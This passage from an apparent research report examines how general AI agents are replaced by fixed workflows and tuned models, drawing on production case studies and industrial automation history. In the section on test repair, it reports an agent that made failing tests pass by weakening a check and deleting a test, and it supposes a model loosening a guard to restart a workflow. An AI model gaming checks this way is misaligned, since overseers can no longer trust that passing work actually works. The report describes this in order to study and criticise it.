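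Testing a program by running it also repeats the task, so testing a payment program would send a real payment twice. Outside a benchmark that resets itself, the owner needs a safe copy of the system or a way to check the result without repeating the action.

### Promotion and demotion at Microsoft

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) gives the fullest account of a system in production. It describes a platform at Microsoft Azure Networking, which runs the network behind Microsoft's cloud services. The platform handles tens of thousands of network incidents per month. It stores procedures called playbooks and moves them between three types of execution as evidence about them builds up.

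| Type | How it runs | Tokens per run | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-led | Agents investigate within set limits, and a person approves any change to the network | 10,000–50,000 | About 50% |
| Hybrid | Steps are fixed, and a model only interprets, classifies or summarises | 1,000–5,000 | About 90% |
| Deterministic | Code does everything | 0 | 100% |

The agent always handles a new kind of incident first. After it succeeds, the platform extracts the tool calls, branches and dependencies from the trace and replaces details such as device names with parameters. By default, a playbook needs at least ten successful runs to become hybrid. At least 90% of its runs must follow the same sequence of actions, none may break a safety rule, and nobody may have overridden it recently. It must also pass tests that the platform generates from the successful traces.

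To become deterministic, the playbook needs at least 50 successful hybrid runs, and the model's classifications must be at least 99% consistent. The rules that replace the model must cover every input variation seen so far and pass all the tests without the model. A person then reviews the code.

The platform automatically demotes a playbook that fails, breaks a safety rule or stops passing its tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a deterministic playbook could no longer read it. The platform moved the playbook back to hybrid, where a model could read the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

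The firmware failure was easy to handle because it was visible. If the update had kept the format but reported the speed in kilobits instead of megabits, the code would have read the number without raising an error. Demotion would then have required some way to detect that the result was wrong.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes checks on the same platform that could detect a change in the task. After each repair, the system compares the device's condition with the expected result, monitors it for a set period, and restores the old settings if the repair has failed. It also uses statistical tests to identify unusual incidents and sends them to people. If one category of incident starts failing too often, the agent loses some of its authority in that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can switch to recommending actions for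 people to carry out.

After eight months, 45% of runs were deterministic, 30% were hybrid and 25% were agent-led. The agent cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%, while the number of incidents had roughly doubled. Agent-led runs therefore fell in number as well as in share, since a quarter of the doubled volume is about half the original volume.

Malik's token figures fit the reported saving. A hybrid run uses about a tenth as many tokens as an agent-led one, so the new mix would use about 72% fewer tokens per incident than agents alone. The quarter of incidents still led by agents would account for nearly nine tenths of the tokens used.

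The results come from one organisation, and the system's author reported them without a controlled comparison. If the platform also moved to cheaper models during those eight months, some of the saving would have happened without any narrowing. At the slower rate that Roodman and Bye measured, 4.7-fold per year, falling prices alone would cut the cost of a run by about 64% in that time. Malik reports that fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary and that none of these affected customers, but gives no failure or demotion rates for the deterministic playbooks. The account is good evidence that a large operator can stop using an agent for most of its runs, but weaker evidence about how much money that saved or how reliable the playbooks are.

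### What ten clean runs can show

If a system fails independently with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. García-Carrasco and colleagues give the same bound, noting that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 74%. The bound on the failure rate falls to about 6% after 50 clean runs and to 1% after 299. A procedure that fails one time in ten would pass all ten runs 35% of the time, but would pass all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

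These are upper bounds on the failure rates, and Malik's other requirements probably keep the actual rates lower. But the bounds apply only to cases like those in the runs. Fifty successes on one model of router are little evidence that the agent will succeed on another model, and no evidence that it will succeed with next year's firmware.

The ten clean runs also came from the agent-led playbook, so the hybrid that replaces it at promotion starts with no record of its own. The hybrid's tests come from the traces of those runs, so they may leave out cases that the runs didn't cover. An owner could reduce this risk by running both versions side by side for a while and comparing their results, though this would delay the saving.

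### How often guards miss a change

A monitor can check for changes before a run fails. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a service that tests its stored web operations every six hours for failures and changes in response format. It tests only operations that read data, since a test payment or deletion would do real damage. A change can also go unnoticed for up to six hours.

It is hard to tell which changes matter. A skill may mention a software version in a comment, where it has no effect, or in an instruction to install that exact version. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a monitor that uses a language model to tell the difference. Simple probes that checked every address and version raised alarms in 40% of cases where nothing relevant had changed. SkillGuard raised none in 599 such cases.

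SkillGuard still missed many real changes. When the researchers supplied a list of changes, it matched 76% of them to the affected skills when it used the best of five language models, and 24% when it used the worst. In a trial on 49 real skills, where it had to find the changes itself, it flagged 12 of the 22 skills that the researchers had identified as outdated. It also flagged two that they had labelled as current but later judged to be outdated.

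The best model found every changed address and version number, but only 60 to 67% of changes to settings, changes to data formats and features being withdrawn. Address and version changes are the obvious ones, and also the most likely to cause a visible error later. Even so, most owners have nothing as capable as SkillGuard. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, says proactive detection of such changes "remains largely absent from current systems".

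The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on who handles the alarm. In the alarm workflow, each false alarm triggers an agent run that costs about 0.16 cents. If a wrong result costs the user $10, preventing one is worth more than 6,000 false alarms, so the guard should raise alarms very readily. If each alarm instead takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, frequent false alarms take up a lot of that time, and people may start to ignore them. SkillGuard favors few false alarms, which suits human maintainers better than a cheap automatic fallback.

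### Repairs that hide the failure

Once a guard has found a problem, a model can try to repair the narrowed system. Fan and colleagues found that a model told only that a skill was out of date repaired it 10% of the time, compared with 78% when it also knew which assumption had failed. The study usually counted a repair as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text, whether or not the skill worked. The model failed in all three cases where a login method had changed, probably because a new login method can require different steps.

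Running the repaired program is a stronger test. In *AutoRPA* (2026), one agent examines where a generated script failed, then another rewrites the script and tests it on all the earlier tasks. If the script still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the system treats the task as too difficult to automate in this way. Without this limit, a model may keep making changes without getting closer to a solution.

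An agent that repairs tests can make them pass by weakening or deleting them. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied a system that wrote and repaired tests for a large business application. It eventually got seven of ten groups of tests to pass. But in one group it had replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with one that would accept almost any value, and in another it had deleted a test that kept failing. Lee therefore counts only five groups as properly repaired.

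This was one application, and Lee classified the results alone, so the rate may differ elsewhere. But the same thing could easily happen to a narrowed system. A model told to restart a stopped workflow could do so by loosening the guard that stopped it, which would turn a visible failure into a silent one. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to what a test checks. For a narrowed system, this would mean letting the model repair the steps but not the guards.

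### Narrow runs in a general system

Three quarters of the runs on Malik's platform follow fixed steps, but the platform still includes the agent, which can try to handle incidents that no playbook covers. The system as a whole therefore remains general, even though each playbook is narrow.

Keeping the agent available can cost very little. The average cost per case is about r + qa, where r is the cost of a workflow run, q is the share of cases that go to the agent, and a is the cost of an agent run. If the alarm workflow handed one case in ten to the agent, the average would be about 0.019 cents, compared with 0.157 cents for the agent alone. The owner would keep about 90% of the saving from using the workflow and could still serve the unusual requests. Removing the agent would save less than 0.02 cents more per case.

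However, the system stays general only if its guards detect failures and send those cases to the agent. The agent never receives a case that fails silently. The alarm workflow in García-Carrasco and colleagues' experiment had no fallback, so it was a narrow program even though a general agent wrote it.

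## What factories, process plants and offices did with settled tasks

Factories were replacing flexible ways of working with rigid ones long before this was possible with software agents. A new product usually starts in a workshop where skilled people use general-purpose machines. If it sells well, production often moves to a line that can make little else. Process plants and offices have gone through similar changes. Their history is useful because it covers decades, while the evidence on how narrowed AI agents survive change covers only a year or two.

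### From workshop to production line

William Abernathy and James Utterback described this pattern in *Patterns of Industrial Innovation* (1978), which divides the development of a product and its production process into three stages. The table below simplifies one of their tables, which Utterback reprinted in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*.

| | Fluid | Transitional | Specific |
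|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Varied, often custom-made | At least one design sells in volume | Mostly standard |
| Equipment | General-purpose, with skilled workers | Some steps automated | Special-purpose, mostly automatic |
| Process | Flexible and inefficient | Becoming more rigid | Efficient and rigid |
| Major changes | Easy | Come in large steps | Expensive |

When a product is new, neither makers nor buyers know exactly what it should do. The design changes often, so a machine built to make one version would soon be useless. Eventually most makers settle on a dominant design, such as the sealed cooling unit in refrigerators or the standardised diesel locomotive. They then compete mainly on price, and sell enough to justify machinery built for that design.

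The resulting process is hard to change because, as Utterback notes, even a minor change may require others elsewhere in the process and in the product. Changes therefore cost a lot and usually gain little, so most improvements are small. This leaves the firm vulnerable to a competitor with a better or much cheaper substitute.

In this account, the product settles before the process does, and the rigid process then makes the product harder to change. Similarly, an office that has turned its expense approvals into a fixed workflow may put off a sensible change to its approval rules because someone would have to rebuild the workflow.

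According to Utterback, firms may move work they can't automate to separate locations or give it to subcontractors. A plant can therefore become almost fully automatic while its suppliers do more handwork than before. Similarly, a firm may report a high share of narrowed runs partly because its hardest cases have gone to someone else.

The model describes mass-produced goods better than industry in general, and Utterback acknowledges that the historical data behind it are incomplete. *Where is Abernathy and Utterback Model?* (Akiike, 2013) traces the familiar version to three works from 1975 to 1978, a less tidy origin than most citations suggest. The 1978 article prints a diagram of the model before its title page and never explains it.

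### Fixed, programmable and flexible automation

Engineers distinguish three types of automation by the volume and variety of what they produce. The definitions below follow Mikell Groover's textbook *Automation, Production Systems, and Computer-Integrated Manufacturing*.

| Type | Volume and variety | How it switches to another product |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | High volume, one product | Someone rebuilds or replaces the machinery |
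| Programmable | Batches of many different products | Production stops while someone loads a new program and changes the tools |
| Flexible | Medium volume, a family of similar products | It switches with almost no lost time |

A line that machines one type of engine block is fixed automation. A computer-controlled lathe is programmable automation, and a group of these machines that can machine a mix of known parts in any order is flexible automation.

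"Flexible" describes a much narrower ability here than "general" does for an AI agent. A flexible group of machines can make any part someone has already programmed, but it can't work out how to make a new one. The closest factory counterpart to a general agent is a skilled worker. The compiled alarm workflow is more like the machines, because it handles different alarms and time shifts but can't do anything with a music library.

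The choice among the three depends on the same break-even calculation as the choice between an agent and a workflow. Suppose a dedicated machine costs $2 million and saves $1 per part compared with a programmable one. At 500,000 parts per year, it pays for itself in four years. If the part's design changes every three years and each change makes the dedicated machine useless, the factory should keep the programmable one.

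### Tesla's robots in 2018

Tesla's Model 3, the first sedan the company tried to mass-produce, shows what can happen when a firm automates too much before it has a working process. Less than a year before the trouble became public, chief executive Elon Musk had boasted that programming robots to build cars quickly would give Tesla an advantage over established carmakers, according to BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*.

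Tesla hoped to make 5,000 of the cars per week in 2018, but it had not reached half that rate when the business school IMD discussed the case in *Tesla's problem*. In April, Musk admitted that "excessive automation" had been a mistake and took the blame for it (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*).

Tesla told investors in its *TSLA Update Letter 2018 1Q* (2018) that it had added "too much automation too quickly". It had brought back manual or partly manual work in some parts of the battery module line, part of the material-handling system, and two steps of general assembly. Tesla described this as temporary and said it still intended to return to full automation.

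The letter supports the view that Tesla automated too early, but some of the tasks may have been unsuitable for robots. Musk said Tesla had automated some "pretty silly things", and Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018) gives the example of a robot that placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. A mat is soft and bends differently each time, so it is hard for a robot to handle even once the process has settled. According to Fortune (2018), Musk told shareholders in June that one of the biggest mistakes had been trying to automate things that are very easy for a person but hard for a robot.

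In a 2021 interview with the video maker Tim Dodd, Musk said that tests had shown the mats weren't needed, so Tesla had built a complicated machine for a step it could have deleted. A compiler working from an agent's traces can also keep a step that isn't needed. El Yadouni and Li found that their payment workflow needed only one of its two ways of finding a recipient.

Most of this account comes from Tesla's own managers, and we can't know how much faster the launch would have gone with fewer robots. Tesla credited the return of manual steps with letting production continue to rise. This worked because people could take over the tasks the machines were failing at. A firm that had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work by hand would have had more trouble.

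### Solving the control problem in advance

Industrial control is a much more exact example of narrowing. A chemical plant, for example, may use model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the plant to predict the results of different sequences of valve movements. It chooses the sequence that best meets its objective within the plant's limits, makes the first move, measures the result and plans again. The controller is narrow, but like an agent it makes a new plan at every step.

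Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002), in *The Explicit Linear Quadratic Regulator for Constrained Systems*, showed how to do this planning before the controller goes into use. Their method applies when the model and limits are linear and the objective is quadratic. The solution divides the plant's possible states into regions with flat boundaries, and a fixed linear rule gives the best move within each region. In use, the controller only has to find the region that contains the plant's current state and do a little arithmetic to apply its rule.

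A small example shows how this works. Let x be the distance of a tank's level from its target, and let u be the correction the controller makes, which must lie between −1 and 1. The next distance is

x′ = x + u,

and the controller minimises x′² + u², which penalises both the remaining error and the effort. Substituting for x′ gives a cost of

(x + u)² + u².

The slope of this cost with respect to u is 2(x + u) + 2u, which is zero when u = −x/2. If x is greater than 2 or less than −2, that correction exceeds the limit. The cost rises as u moves away from −x/2 in either direction, so the best permitted correction in those cases is the limit itself.

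| Region | Best correction |
|---|---|
| x below −2 | u = 1 |
| x from −2 to 2 | u = −x/2 |
| x above 2 | u = −1 |

If the level starts 6 units too high, this rule reduces the excess to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and then 0.25. An optimiser that solved the problem again at every step would make exactly the same moves, because the designer has the whole problem in writing and can solve it for every possible state. A distilled student isn't guaranteed to match its teacher, because it learns from a sample of the teacher's behaviour.

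The difficulty is the number of regions. In each region, the best plan reaches a different set of limits. Each correction can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or between them, so a plan with N corrections can have up to 3^N combinations. That is 59,049 for ten corrections and about 3.5 billion for 20. If the plant has five valves and the controller plans ten steps ahead, the plan has 50 corrections and the maximum is 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23.

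Many of these combinations never occur. If the controller in the example plans two steps ahead and adds up the penalties for both, only five of the nine combinations are possible, and the rule for the first move is u = −0.6x, clipped at the limits. Engineers can sometimes save memory by merging regions that have the same rule for the first move. But the number of regions tends to grow quickly with more valves, limits and steps. Stored solutions therefore suit small, fast systems, and large plants usually keep the optimiser running.

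A stored solution is also right only for the problem the designer solved. Suppose energy becomes more expensive and the owner now wants to minimise x′² + 2u². The best correction near the target becomes −x/3, but the stored rule still uses −x/2, and nothing in its operation reveals the mistake. With a running optimiser, the owner would change one number. A designer who expects a limit or a target to change can make it another input to the table, much as a compiler turns a value that varies between runs into a parameter, but this also adds regions.

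### Simple loops in process plants

Most industrial controllers have no optimiser, either running or stored. They use a PID loop, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the difference between the target and the measured value, the controller's output is

u = K₁e + K₂ × (the sum of e over time) + K₃ × (the rate at which e is changing).

Three constants determine the whole policy of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. In *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* (2002), Desborough and Miller of Honeywell reported that 97% of the more than 11,000 regulatory controllers they surveyed in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper used PID. The figure is old, but PID is still the standard choice for holding a temperature, flow or pressure at its target.

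A PID loop can handle a lot of change with a simple rule. If someone leaves a door open in a heated room, the temperature falls and the error persists, so the sum in the second term grows until the heater makes up for the lost heat. The controller doesn't detect the door and its rule hasn't changed, but it keeps measuring the temperature and adjusting the heater. A script that replays actions without checking their effects can't do this, which explains its brittleness better than its fixed rule does.

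PID loops still need maintenance. Desborough and Miller rated only about a third of the controllers as acceptable or better. More than a third were running in open loop, so they weren't correcting anything. A sticking valve or a change in the plant can make the old constants unsuitable, and a plant with thousands of loops may not have enough engineers to retune them. A fixed policy can therefore stay in place long after it stops working well.

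Large plants often combine planning and fixed rules in layers. A predictive controller sets targets for many PID loops every minute or so, and the loops hold those targets from second to second. The controller runs all the time, whereas the agent in Malik's network platform at Microsoft waits for incidents that the fixed playbooks can't handle. An AI agent could work like the controller, setting goals for narrow systems, and it would then remain in regular use no matter how many of the individual tasks became fixed.

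### Software robots in offices

Robotic process automation uses software that operates other programs through their screens, as a clerk would. A developer records or draws a sequence of steps, such as logging in, copying an account number, pasting it into a second program and pressing Save. Firms don't have to change either program, which makes this attractive to those with old systems that nobody wants to modify.

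*Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018) sorts office work by how often each type of task recurs. A few types are so common that it is worth building a proper connection between the programs involved. Many others are so rare that people have to do them. Software robots take over the types in between, which recur too seldom to justify a new system but often enough to justify recording the steps. Compiled workflows could extend automation to rarer tasks because they cost even less to build.

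The savings from automation can be large. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2015) describes a mobile phone company that began by automating two tasks, moving customers to new SIM cards and applying credits to their accounts. By April 2015, more than 160 robots were processing 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, and the company estimated a three-year return of 650 to 800%. This was a successful case with unusually high volumes, so it doesn't show what a typical firm should expect.

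The evidence on failures is poor. The consultancy EY said in *Get Ready for Robots* (2016) that it had seen 30 to 50% of initial projects fail. Deloitte's *The Robots Are Ready. Are You?* (2017) found that only 3% of the organisations surveyed had expanded to 50 or more robots. Tricentis, which sells testing software, cites a Forrester survey in which 45% of firms had robots break at least weekly. All three companies sell help with such problems, and none of these figures shows how often a single robot breaks or what it costs to repair.

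Those two quantities matter more than the number of firms that have ever had a breakage. Suppose a firm has 100 robots, each robot breaks four times a year, and each repair takes half a day. Repairs take 200 working days a year, nearly a full-time job. If each robot saves 20 days of clerical work a year, repairs use up a tenth of the saving, but if each saves only two days, they use up all of it. A breakage rate that is tolerable for a common task can therefore be a good reason to stop automating a rare one.

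Vendors of these robots have since moved towards AI agents. In April 2025 UiPath, one of the largest, launched a platform that combines agents, software robots and people. The agents handle work that needs judgement, while the robots still follow fixed procedures. Automation Anywhere, a competitor, has made a similar change.

Here the narrow systems came before the general ones, the reverse of the order in the hypothesis. Vendors had automated the regular steps, but their customers still had unreadable forms, unusual requests and other exceptions. The vendors also had a commercial reason to sell something new. The robots remained after agents arrived, and an agent can call one as a tool. AutoRPA shows that this combination can also start with agents, which write and repair the scripts.

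### AI that designs the rule and then leaves

A firm can also use a general AI system to write a fixed policy for a task that no agent has done. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. The better programs go into a database and help determine the prompts for the next round, so the programs improve over many rounds.

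Google applied AlphaEvolve to Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine may run out of processors while it still has plenty of memory, which is then useless because a job needs both. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for choosing machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. By May 2025, Google had been using the rule for more than a year.

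Google DeepMind's white paper on the system prints the rule. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + c/m + m/c),

and a higher score is better. Suppose a job needs two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with four free processors and 16 gigabytes gives c = 0.5 and m = 0.5, for a score of −3. A machine with four free processors and 80 gigabytes gives c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, for a score of −5.8. The rule prefers the first machine, where the job uses processors and memory in balance. On the other, it would leave 72 gigabytes with only two processors to use them.

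Borg makes this choice without running a language model. According to the white paper, Google preferred the rule to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read it. Google DeepMind says the rule is also easier to debug, predict and deploy. These are the company's own claims, but the formula is short enough to make the one about readability believable.

The company has since used the system to find more rules of this kind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports better policies for deciding what to keep in a cache, found in two days, where earlier work took people months. Another set of rules cut the extra data written by Spanner, Google's database, by 20%. AlphaEvolve also designed a circuit, which chief scientist Jeff Dean described as counterintuitive, for one of Google's AI chips. Nobody can edit that circuit once the chip is made, so AI can produce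 policies that are much more rigid, and harder to understand, than Borg's.

The Borg rule didn't replace an agent, so this isn't narrowing in the strict sense, and a measure that tracked only the tasks agents stopped doing wouldn't count it. The approach needs an automatic way to score each candidate rule. Google can simulate how well a rule packs jobs onto machines, but a firm has no equally good way to score thousands of possible policies for replying to complaints.

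Industrial controllers are another good place to use AI only at design time. A programmable logic controller is a rugged computer that reads sensors, runs a short program and switches equipment on or off, often repeating this cycle many times per second. A language model is usually too slow to do this, but it can write the program.

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih et al., 2024) tested this with a system that checks the model's code with a grammar checker and a compiler, then uses a verification tool to test whether the program can reach a state that breaks a written requirement. The system returns any errors to the model, and an engineer can step in. The full method raised the rate of successful code generation from 47% to 72%, and experts' average rating of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. Current models are much stronger than those of 2024, so the failure rate is a poor guide to what is possible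 now. The division of labour is the more lasting result. The model writes an ordinary program, and engineers can test it before installing it on the machine that runs it, which also matters for certification.

### General robots on the production line

Some factories are now moving in the opposite direction. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a general robot model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). The model turns images and instructions into movements. It can run on different robots, from humanoids to a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers (Dotson, 2026, *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*).

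Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets and placed them in assigned containers. One model followed the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time in the trial, which the companies call a proof of concept.

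According to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a Chinese report on the launch, the brackets lay loose in a bin and had to go into the containers in the order the production line needed them. Fixed machinery handles this sort of job badly because the parts lie differently each time and the order varies. The robot was therefore competing with the people who do the work that earlier automation left to them. The trial gives no reason to think that a humanoid would replace a welding robot that repeats the same movement all day.

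A success rate of 96% is impressive for a general model but could still be too low for a production line. If the rate applies to each bracket and a car needs ten, the chance of a complete set without an error is 0.96^10, or about 66%, compared with 96% if the rate applies to complete sets. As 宋 points out, the companies did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or the speed of the line, so it is impossible to calculate what the robot would cost per correctly filled container.

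The trial also involved some narrowing, because the companies gave a general model further training before relying on it in the factory. 宋 reports Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of this training improved the model considerably and that performance fell only slightly on the real line.

Without a comparable effort, performance can be uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, on three other tasks, the new model succeeded 93% of the time at closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model's rates were 0%, 29% and 0%. General robots are improving quickly, but for now a factory would have to test each job separately.

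If a few weeks of training can prepare a robot for a new job, the case for dedicated machinery gets weaker. A factory could buy the robot before the product's design was final and retrain it when the design changed. The factory would no longer have to recover the robot's cost over the life of one product. A dedicated machine would still be the better choice where speed and volume were high enough, but the product would need a larger market to justify it.

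### Cheap reprogramming and falling prices

A production line is hard to change because its owner has spent a lot on machinery for one product, and because the parts of the process depend on one another. The first obstacle is much smaller for software. García-Carrasco and colleagues' compiler produced the alarm workflow in a few minutes for about four cents, so throwing it away costs almost nothing.

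A firm can therefore write a fixed policy for a task that repeats only dozens of times, whereas a factory might need to make millions of parts to justify fixed machinery. Narrowing too early is also easier to undo. If Tesla's conveyors had been compiled workflows, the company could have deleted them and returned to the old method the same afternoon. A fixed policy might last only a week before an agent wrote another, while a production line stays in place for years.

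The dependence between parts is harder to remove. If the payroll program, the tax report and the bank all rely on a workflow's output, someone has to check all three before changing the output's format. Staff may have to learn a new procedure, and a certified system may need fresh approval. This work remains even if a model can rewrite the code in minutes, so workflows at the centre of a large organisation could become almost as hard to change as machinery.

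Over the long run, rising wages in industrial countries strengthened the case for dedicated equipment, because the alternative to a machine was usually a worker. Agents, by contrast, have been getting several times cheaper each year for a given level of performance, which weakens the case for replacing them with compiled workflows. Industrial history is therefore a poor guide to how strongly costs will push firms to narrow their agents, even though narrowing software is far easier than building a production line.

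## What companies running AI agents do now

Of 20 teams running AI agents in 2025, 16 had fixed the main sequence of steps in advance, but 17 used closed general models to carry them out. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Fourteen of the agents were in full production and six were pilots with real users. The researchers also ran an online survey with 306 responses and based their main results on the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use.

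The researchers looked for successful deployments, starting with their own professional contacts, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They therefore treat the results as evidence of how people build agents, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

### Fixed steps and general models

One of the agents prepares insurance approval requests for doctors. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model works out how to do each step.

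A program fixes the order of this agent's steps (its control flow), but the model it uses is general and could also do unrelated tasks, such as writing a poem. How fixed the control flow is and how general the model is can vary independently.

| | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Program sets the order of steps | The insurance agent | The compiled alarm workflow |
| Model chooses the steps | The agent whose runs produced that workflow | An agent that maintains one company's computing infrastructure |

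The infrastructure agent was the only one of the 20 that could explore without constraints, and it did so in a sandbox where automatic tests checked its work. It was also one of the few with a specialised model, which the team had fine-tuned because the volume of work made closed models too expensive.

In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. These figures measure supervision better than narrowness, because an agent that stops for approval after four steps may have chosen all four itself.

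### Why most teams left the model alone

Fourteen of the 20 teams did not train their models further. Two said the models were already good enough. Others said that training took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

Upgrades shorten the life of a tuned model, just as changes to the task do. If the task changes about once a year and the team also retrains for two upgrades a year, each tuned model lasts about four months on average instead of twelve, so the team has a third as long to recover its cost.

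The savings were also small compared with the other costs of the work. Many of these agents help doctors, senior engineers and other expensive staff. If an agent saves an expert an hour worth $100 and uses $1 of computing, switching to a model that costs a tenth as much saves another 90 cents, and a slight fall in accuracy could easily cost more than that.

Speed gave some teams a better reason to train. Of the four teams with strict limits on response time, three used tuned models. Four teams are too few to establish a pattern, but the result makes sense because a caller won't wait while a large model works through a problem. Most of the other agents worked in the background, where a delay of several minutes was acceptable.

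Upgrading a general model still takes work, however, because prompts and tests also end up fitted to one model's behaviour. One of the teams kept an old model running beside its replacement because the newer one broke existing workflows. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) also reports failures after model changes, drawing on 20 interviews in 12 organisations and a wider survey of people who build software-engineering agents.

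### Fixed from the start

Pan and colleagues studied agents at one point in time, so their results can't show that agents narrow as their tasks settle. Most of the teams with fixed workflows had put models inside an existing business process. The insurance agent's three steps, for example, probably existed on paper before anyone built the agent, so its fixed workflow isn't evidence that it narrowed over time.

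One result in the survey hints at a change over time. Research prototypes ran for many more steps than deployed agents before a person intervened, which is consistent with developers experimenting freely at first and adding limits later. But the prototypes and deployed agents were different systems, and people may build prototypes for harder tasks.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) suggests that companies also limit agents because the agents lack information about the company's products or because nobody can check the output well enough. The paper is based on interviews with 16 practitioners in 12 companies that develop software. Seven companies used AI mainly as an assistant, four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code, and one ran several agents together. Four of the 12 had tried more capable systems but hadn't put them into regular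 use, largely for these two reasons.

If an agent is limited because its owner can't check its work well, better checking would give it more freedom on the same task. The agent would then start narrow and become more general as its owner learned to trust it, which is the reverse of the order in the hypothesis.

### Moving decisions from a model into code

Will Larson gives a clearer example of narrowing over time in *Building an internal agent*. At Imprint, a financial technology company, engineers post links to code changes in a chat channel for colleagues to review. Larson wanted each link marked once its change had been merged, so that nobody would waste time opening it. A model read the last ten messages, looked up each change on GitHub and added the marks. It mostly worked, but it sometimes marked changes still waiting for review, and then nobody reviewed them.

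The team changed its system so that a Python script could coordinate a workflow instead of the model. The script has the same tools and permissions, and it can still call a model for a particular step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can almost always turn the old prompt into a script in one attempt.

The hypothesis predicts this order, with a model in charge first and code later. But the team switched because the model was unreliable or slow, not because the task had settled. Every workflow at Imprint still starts with a model in control, and many stay that way. A task the model handles well may never become a script, however often it repeats. Larson doesn't say how many workflows have moved to code.

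Salesforce made a similar change to Agentforce, its platform for building business agents. In the earlier version, a model made every decision during the conversation. Even a simple exchange took at least three model calls: one to choose which part of the agent should handle it, one to choose an action and one to write the reply. The same request could take a different route each time, which made it hard to test an agent or explain its actions to an auditor.

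The new version has been generally available since February 2026 and includes a language called Agent Script. Developers write some instructions as code and others as prompts, and a compiler turns the result into a graph. The platform calls a model where the graph has prompts and for certain other jobs, such as writing the final reply. Salesforce advises developers to write decisions as code whenever they can.

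Its example is a bank transfer. The script checks that the customer has given both accounts and a valid amount, then compares the amount with the transfer limit. The platform keeps the transfer off the list of actions the model can take until all the checks pass. If the amount is too high, the model explains the options to the customer, but it can't override the limit.

Developers previously tried to get this control with prompts. In *Agentforce's Agent Script*, ben Izzy recalls early agents with instructions of the form "do X, then Y, then Z". The instructions worked well for general reasoning but were hard to trust when they governed permissions or security.

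Agent Script is good evidence that Salesforce, a large supplier, found that leaving too much control to the model was a problem. It is weaker evidence that agents narrow as their tasks stabilize, because Salesforce doesn't report how much of its customers' work has moved into code. The scripts also come from business rules, which a developer can write before the agent has handled any cases. For example, a bank would want a transfer limit on a new service as much as on an old one.

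### Fin replaces a general model

Some companies have narrowed the model instead. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, sells an agent called Fin. Fin's main answering model was first a version of GPT, then Claude Sonnet 4.0. In 2026, Intercom replaced Sonnet with Apex 1.0, a model it had trained for customer service, and moved nearly all English-language chat and email conversations to the new model, according to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*.

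According to figures Intercom gave VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without human help. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 tied at 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Fin handled more than two million conversations a week, so a two-point gain would mean about 40,000 more resolved each week. Intercom also says Apex is faster and much cheaper. Intercom is reporting on its own product, but it moved almost all of Fin's conversations to Apex, which suggests it believes the figures.

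Fin now runs on nine specialised models. They include a language detector, a router that determines when to involve a person, and a version of Apex for procedures with several steps. Intercom reports that this version resolved 15% more cases than Claude Sonnet 5, the best general model Intercom tested for the job.

This comes close to narrowing as defined here. Intercom trained the models partly on past Fin conversations, many of which general models had handled, and got a cheaper system for one kind of work. Apex is still much broader than a script because it writes free text and deals with whatever customers ask. Intercom also replaced Apex 1.0 with a second version built on a stronger base model, so the policy is fixed only between releases.

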